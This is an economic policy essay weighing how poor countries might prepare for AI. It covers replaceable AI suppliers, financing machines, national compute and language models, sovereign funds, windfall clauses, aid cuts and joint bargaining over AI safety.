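Governments can also waste money adapting models. OpenAI's models became almost as good in Japanese as in English without help from the Japanese government. A ministry that pays to retrain a model in its national language may find that a general-purpose chatbot released a year later does better. Local recordings, medical records and test questions are safer investments because developers can use them with any model.

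The bank suggests that public buyers promise in advance to buy a product if it works, as donors have done for vaccines. For example, a government could offer $2 a student for an AI mathematics tutor that raises scores by a set amount in an independent trial. If it capped the offer at a million students, it would spend at most $2 million plus the cost of the trial, and it would pay nothing to developers whose tutors failed. This requires someone who can run a fair trial, but more than half of the agencies the bank surveyed in poorer countries had no way to evaluate AI.

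For public services, the bank's foreword favours AI that makes predictions in government offices over chatbots that deal with the public. This preference is consistent with the evidence from trials, where weather forecasts did better than chatbots advising health workers. It is harder to reconcile with the hope, also expressed in the foreword, of bringing expert knowledge to millions of people by text message and voice call.

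The bank declines to predict how capable AI will become, and argues that AI's value to poor countries will depend more on how well they use it than on its capability. That is sensible for uses such as AI tutors and crop forecasts, but the bank offers little advice on what a country should do if robots take over most physical work abroad.

### Suppliers that a government can replace

A country that depends on foreign AI could lose access to it. The World Bank notes that the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since 2018, and that China has restricted exports of rare earths and the technology to process them. A country that tried to build everything itself would still depend on foreign suppliers, since a data centre in Nairobi, for example, would need American-designed chips made in Taiwan.

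The bank instead proposes that governments buy AI from several countries and make the suppliers easy to replace. A tax office, for example, would keep its own data and a set of test questions, and connect to the AI model through a standard interface. If the supplier raised its prices or cut off service, the office could run the same tests on another model and switch. India's UPI and Brazil's Pix apply this idea to payments by connecting many banks and apps to one shared system.

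This costs little and protects well against one company's price rises, but less well against pressure from governments. Nearly all the leading suppliers are American or Chinese, and either government could press a small country to stop using the other's technology. Systems from different countries may also work badly together or come with conflicting rules. As a further safeguard, the bank suggests running open models on computers shared with neighbouring countries. If cut off, a government would keep any model it had already downloaded, but it would still need replacement chips.

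### Helping firms accumulate machines

Latham-Proença's plan is for a world in which transformative AI has arrived and machines produce most of the growth. Poor countries would need as many productive machines as they could get, but their exports would earn fewer dollars and foreign loans would cost more. Countries that invested too little would produce too little to pay for the next year's investment.

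To escape this trap, governments could find out what stops each kind of firm from investing and remove the obstacle. One flour mill may be unable to borrow, for example, while another has the money but no technician to repair the equipment. Once firms have some machines, they can use the profits to buy more. If a machine earns 15% a year after costs, the stock of machines doubles in about ten years if the owner reinvests half the profits, and in about five if the owner reinvests everything.

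Someone still has to finance the first machines. Tadepalli compares the plan to the "financial repression" of East Asia's boom years, when governments made people save at very low interest rates so that businesses could borrow cheaply. South Korea's government controlled the banks and often lent to exporters at rates below inflation. In Singapore, compulsory savings contributions from workers and their employers reached 50% of wages in 1984.

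Savers can lose a lot under such a policy. Suppose a family deposits $100 at 3% interest while prices rise by 8% a year. After ten years, its savings will buy only what $62 buys today. If the deposit had earned 5% a year after inflation, it would buy what $163 buys today. If growth is fast, the family may gain more from higher wages than it loses on its savings. That happened in South Korea, where the new factories needed workers. Automated factories would need far fewer, so to compensate savers the government would have to tax the owners or give savers shares in the machines.

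Saving at home also doesn't supply enough foreign currency. In a country of 20 million people with an average income of $2,000, saving an extra 5% of GDP would raise $2 billion a year, the price of 20,000 robots at $100,000 each. But if only a fifth of what families buy is imported, cutting their spending by $2 billion frees just $400 million of foreign currency, enough to import 4,000 robots. The other $1.6 billion could pay for buildings, roads and power lines that local workers can build.

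Governments would also find it harder to tell which firms deserve the loans. South Korea could judge firms by their exports, because foreign customers had no political reason to buy bad products. If exports disappear, politicians can more easily lend to their friends and present the loans as industrial policy. Rethink Priorities adds that such policy is harder to direct with confidence when technology changes quickly. World Trade Organization rules also restrict several tools that East Asian countries used. They ban subsidies tied to exports, for example, although the poorest countries are exempt from that ban. DT Next reports that the United States, the European Union and China accounted for almost half of the more than 2,500 industrial-policy measures introduced worldwide in 2023, and that they often bent or broke the rules.

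The plan conflicts with the World Bank's advice on jobs. The bank warns developing countries not to copy the United States, where businesses pay less than 5% tax on automation equipment and software but about 25% on the cost of hiring people to do the same work. If AI's effects are modest, the bank is surely right, because subsidised machines would destroy jobs for little gain. If robots transform the leading economies, keeping machines out would protect jobs for a while but leave developing countries much further behind. Governments can partly avoid this dilemma by removing tariffs on machines and taxes on hiring at the same time, though they would have to replace the revenue.

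Latham-Proença doesn't predict that transformative AI will arrive. The essay cites the economists Moll and Imas, who call double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years "extremely unlikely" and expect 4–5% a year. Cheaper credit and reliable electricity would still help firms at that rate, but forcing families to save for robots would be hard to justify.

### National computing centres and language models

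India has the largest programme of this kind among the poorer countries. In 2024 its government approved about 103.7 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, or about 17 cents per Indian per year. More than 40% of the budget was for computing. By late 2025 the programme was offering start-ups and researchers about 38,000 AI chips, fewer than some individual American data centres contain, at a subsidised price of under a dollar an hour.

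The mission also gave the start-up Sarvam AI the use of 4,096 advanced chips, a subsidy worth about $11 million. Sarvam built its first large model after the award by adapting one from the French company Mistral, and critics mocked how few people downloaded it. In February 2026 Sarvam released larger models that it had trained from scratch. India has therefore shown that it can train a serious model for much less than the leading companies spend, but not yet that Indian firms produce more as a result.

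Chile's national AI centre led a cheaper project, Latam-GPT, with partners across Latin America. They adapted Meta's open Llama model on an initial budget of about $550,000 and launched the new model in February 2026. Nigeria's N-ATLaS, released in 2025, is also built on Llama and covers Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian English. Most Latin Americans can already use ordinary chatbots in Spanish or Portuguese, so Latam-GPT will probably be most useful for indigenous languages and for questions about local history and law.

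*AI, Innovation and the Public Good* cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as a reason for hope, because its R1 model performed similarly to OpenAI's best while running on less advanced chips. But anyone can download R1 for free, which gives a poor country less reason to train its own model.

*Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, published by the Center for Global Development in November 2026, warns that high public debt leaves little room for expensive AI industrial policy and that governments often measure its full cost poorly. Bove (2026) reports in *Before AI gains materialize* that Moody's, which rates government debt, expects the spending and debt risk to arrive before the gains.

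The cost of tax breaks is easy to underestimate because they don't appear in a budget as spending. India has offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047. If a data centre makes $100 million a year in profit and the normal tax rate is 25%, the government gives up $500 million in tax over a 20-year holiday. It loses nothing if the company would otherwise have gone elsewhere, but governments rarely know whether that is the case. The World Bank fears that countries will undercut one another until the public bears most of the risk and the companies take most of the profit.

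For most countries, renting computing power abroad is cheaper than building a national data centre, and small countries can share a regional one, as the African Union has proposed. The Tony Blair Institute's *Delivering AI Impact* recommends moving money from existing budgets, reforming purchasing and attracting private investors. This avoids new debt, but a health ministry may have to pay for software with money meant for nurses. The institute gets much of its funding from the foundation of Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle sells cloud computing to governments.

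### Claims on AI income

A poor country could buy shares in AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). This would give it some of the AI rents that otherwise go to richer countries. The shares would also act as insurance, because they might rise in value in the same years that AI took away the country's call-centre work.

Poor countries have little to invest in AI companies. Suppose a government saves 1% of an average income of $2,000, or $20 a person, every year for ten years and buys shares in these companies. Even if the shares return 20% a year, the fund ends up with about $520 a person, and paying out 5% of that would give each person $26 a year. At a 5% return, the fund would reach only about $250 a person. A government that pays 10% interest on its debts might do better to repay them. If the AI boom collapsed, the shares would also lose value just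 when foreign lenders were pulling out.

Latham-Proença considers such funds a distraction from getting machines into local firms. Malawi could earn dividends from shares in a Californian company without any Malawian firm learning to run an automated workshop. The objection is weaker for a country too unstable to use machines productively, though it might also manage a fund badly.

AI companies could instead promise to share extraordinary profits. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", a binding commitment that a company would sign before it knew whether it would make such profits. Suppose a company promised 20% of any profit above 1% of world output, which is currently about $1.1 trillion. It would owe nothing at today's profit levels, but if it made $2.2 trillion in a year, it would owe $220 billion, more than all official aid in 2025.

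The main attraction of a windfall clause, in which a company promises to share exceptionally large profits, is that the promise costs least to make while such profits seem unlikely. No leading AI company has signed one. A company could also avoid paying by moving its profits to another firm, and its shareholders would have a strong reason to fight the clause in court once it became expensive. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, with the rest due to its non-profit parent, but it removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

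Governments could share the income through taxes, but no international body can collect them. Recent attempts to tax technology companies across borders have been discouraging. Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it, and in January 2026 governments agreed to exempt American multinationals from much of the global minimum tax. Ghana or Nepal would have far less bargaining power than Canada.

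Sharing 1% of world output equally among everyone in low- and middle-income countries would give each person about $160 a year, or 8% of average income in sub-Saharan Africa. Sending the money directly to people would make it harder for rulers to live off it, as some do with oil revenue. Cash can also raise production. Dennis Egger and colleagues studied transfers of about $1,000 to each of more than 10,000 poor households in western Kenya, and estimated that every dollar raised local output by about $2.50, with very little inflation.

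### Aid after the cuts

Official aid fell by about 23% in 2025, after adjusting for inflation, to roughly $174 billion, according to preliminary OECD figures. It was the largest annual fall on record. The United States, which closed its aid agency, USAID, made most of the cuts. Britain plans to reduce its aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. Aid for health fell by about a fifth in 2025, to $39 billion.

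Private donors and AI companies have made large promises since then. The Gates Foundation said in May 2025 that it would spend $200 billion over 20 years. In October 2025 OpenAI's non-profit parent committed $25 billion, with no deadline, to work on curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks. Amodei wrote in early 2026 that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Coefficient Giving wrote in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it expects the AI boom to produce a surge of new philanthropy.

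But little of this money is specifically for poor countries. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI promised $50 million to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028. Official aid fell by about $50 billion in a single year, roughly a thousand times as much. To replace that amount every year, philanthropists would need an endowment of about $1 trillion that paid out 5% annually.

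Donors therefore have to choose between saving lives now and preparing for transformative AI. A $10 million grant for malaria nets would save about 2,000 lives, at roughly the $5,000 per life that the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates. By Coefficient Giving's method, speeding up adoption by one year everywhere is worth 115 million lives. On these figures, the grant would do more good if spent on preparation, provided it had a better than 1-in-57,500 chance of speeding up adoption by that much.

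Those odds depend on the 115 million figure, which assumes that growth in the leading economies reaches 18%. If there is only a 1% chance of such growth and preparation is worthless otherwise, the grant needs a 1-in-575 chance of speeding up adoption across the whole developing world. Nobody knows how to estimate that chance for a $10 million research programme, whereas the evidence for malaria nets comes from trials with tens of thousands of children.

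Some preparation is cheap enough to fund anyway. In June 2026 Coefficient Giving invited proposals for $10–30 million of work on AI's effects on economies, health systems and science (Mousa, 2026, *A New $10–30M RFP on AI's Impacts*). Even $30 million is less than 0.1% of annual health aid. Good uses of such money would include trials that follow patients' health and studies of what stops African firms from buying machines.

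Cutting proven programmes to pay for AI pilots would be a mistake under almost any forecast of AI progress. Health programmes will still be worthwhile if AI succeeds. A contributor to a Center for Global Development discussion points out that people will still need physical medicine and trucks to deliver it. Children who survive malaria and learn to read will also be better able to use whatever AI brings.

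### A say in AI safety

The World Bank's foreword advises developing countries to let richer ones worry about whether AI could cause human extinction. A health minister in Malawi does have more urgent problems. Few governments in poor countries have the specialists to examine an advanced model, and the companies that build such models might ignore these governments.

A catastrophe that began in California or Beijing would spread to poorer countries, which have fewer ways to cope with an engineered disease or a cyberattack on their banks. Less extreme harm has already reached them. In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that a hacker had used Anthropic's Claude to steal sensitive Mexican data.

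Poor countries may also want a different balance of risk and speed. Slowing AI down could prevent a disaster, but it could also delay a cure for a disease that mostly kills African children. Governments that stand to lose from moving too fast and from moving too slowly have a strong claim to take part in the decision, whichever pace they favor.

Few developing countries currently take part in international AI governance. A United Nations advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of seven major international AI initiatives outside the UN. Kenya was the only African country among the founders of the international network of AI safety institutes. In its overview, the World Bank urges developing countries to take an active part in AI governance, including the UN's new Global Dialogue, but this advice is hard to reconcile with the foreword.

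Poor countries have won concessions on global risks before. India and China stayed out of the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer until rich countries agreed to help pay for substitutes for the banned chemicals. On AI, developing countries can offer minerals, sites for data centres, a large share of future customers and their cooperation in enforcing any agreement. In return, they could ask for warnings about dangerous incidents, access to safety test results and a share of AI income. They would have to bargain as a group, because a company can easily do without any one small market.

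A team of five specialists might cost a government $250,000 a year, and several countries could share one. The team would have only a small chance of changing the outcome, but it would cost little.

### Choosing before the effects are known

| Proposal | Main cost | If AI's effects are small | If they are large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, internet and basic schooling | High | Worthwhile without AI | Needed to use AI and machines |
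| Local data, testing and replaceable suppliers | Low | Better public services | Easier to switch to better models |
| Easier credit and lower tariffs on machines | Moderate, partly lost tax revenue | Firms buy ordinary machines | Firms adopt robots sooner |
| Forced saving to buy AI machines | High, mostly borne by savers | Probably a waste | Could raise growth a great deal |
| National models built from scratch | High | Poor value | Soon outdated without constant spending |
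| Sovereign fund of AI shares | Money unavailable at home | May lose money | Some income, limited by what the country invested |
| Windfall clause | Almost nothing for poor countries | Pays nothing | Could exceed all aid, if companies honour it |
| Proven health programmes | High, but cheap per life saved | Save lives | Save lives until better treatments arrive |
| Joint bargaining over AI safety | Very low | Little lost | Might help prevent a disaster or win a share of the gains |

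The strongest options are worthwhile in both of the last two columns, or cost so little that being wrong hardly matters. Electricity and schooling also take years to provide, so a government that waits for proof of transformative AI will start too late.

A government can prepare for forced saving without starting it. It could work out now how to give savers a share in the robots their money buys, and begin only when robots abroad do a job for less than local workers cost. Buying robots before then would waste the savings, and a government with no plan might give the money to the firms with the best connections.
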